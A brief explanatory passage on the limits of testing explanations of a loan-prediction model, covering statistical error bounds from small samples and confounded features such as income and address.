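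The most serious limitation is that good results on some inputs don't guarantee good results on others. Even if all ten loan predictions had been right, they could still be wrong for up to about 26% of similar applications. A hundred correct predictions would lower that limit to about 3%, but only for applications like the ones tested. Mayne and colleagues warn that their measure describes average cases and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

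Correct predictions can also support the wrong explanation. If the high earners in the test all live in wealthy areas, "income" and "address" lead to the same predictions, and the evaluator can't tell which one the model uses. The test needs some high earners from poor areas and some low earners from wealthy ones.
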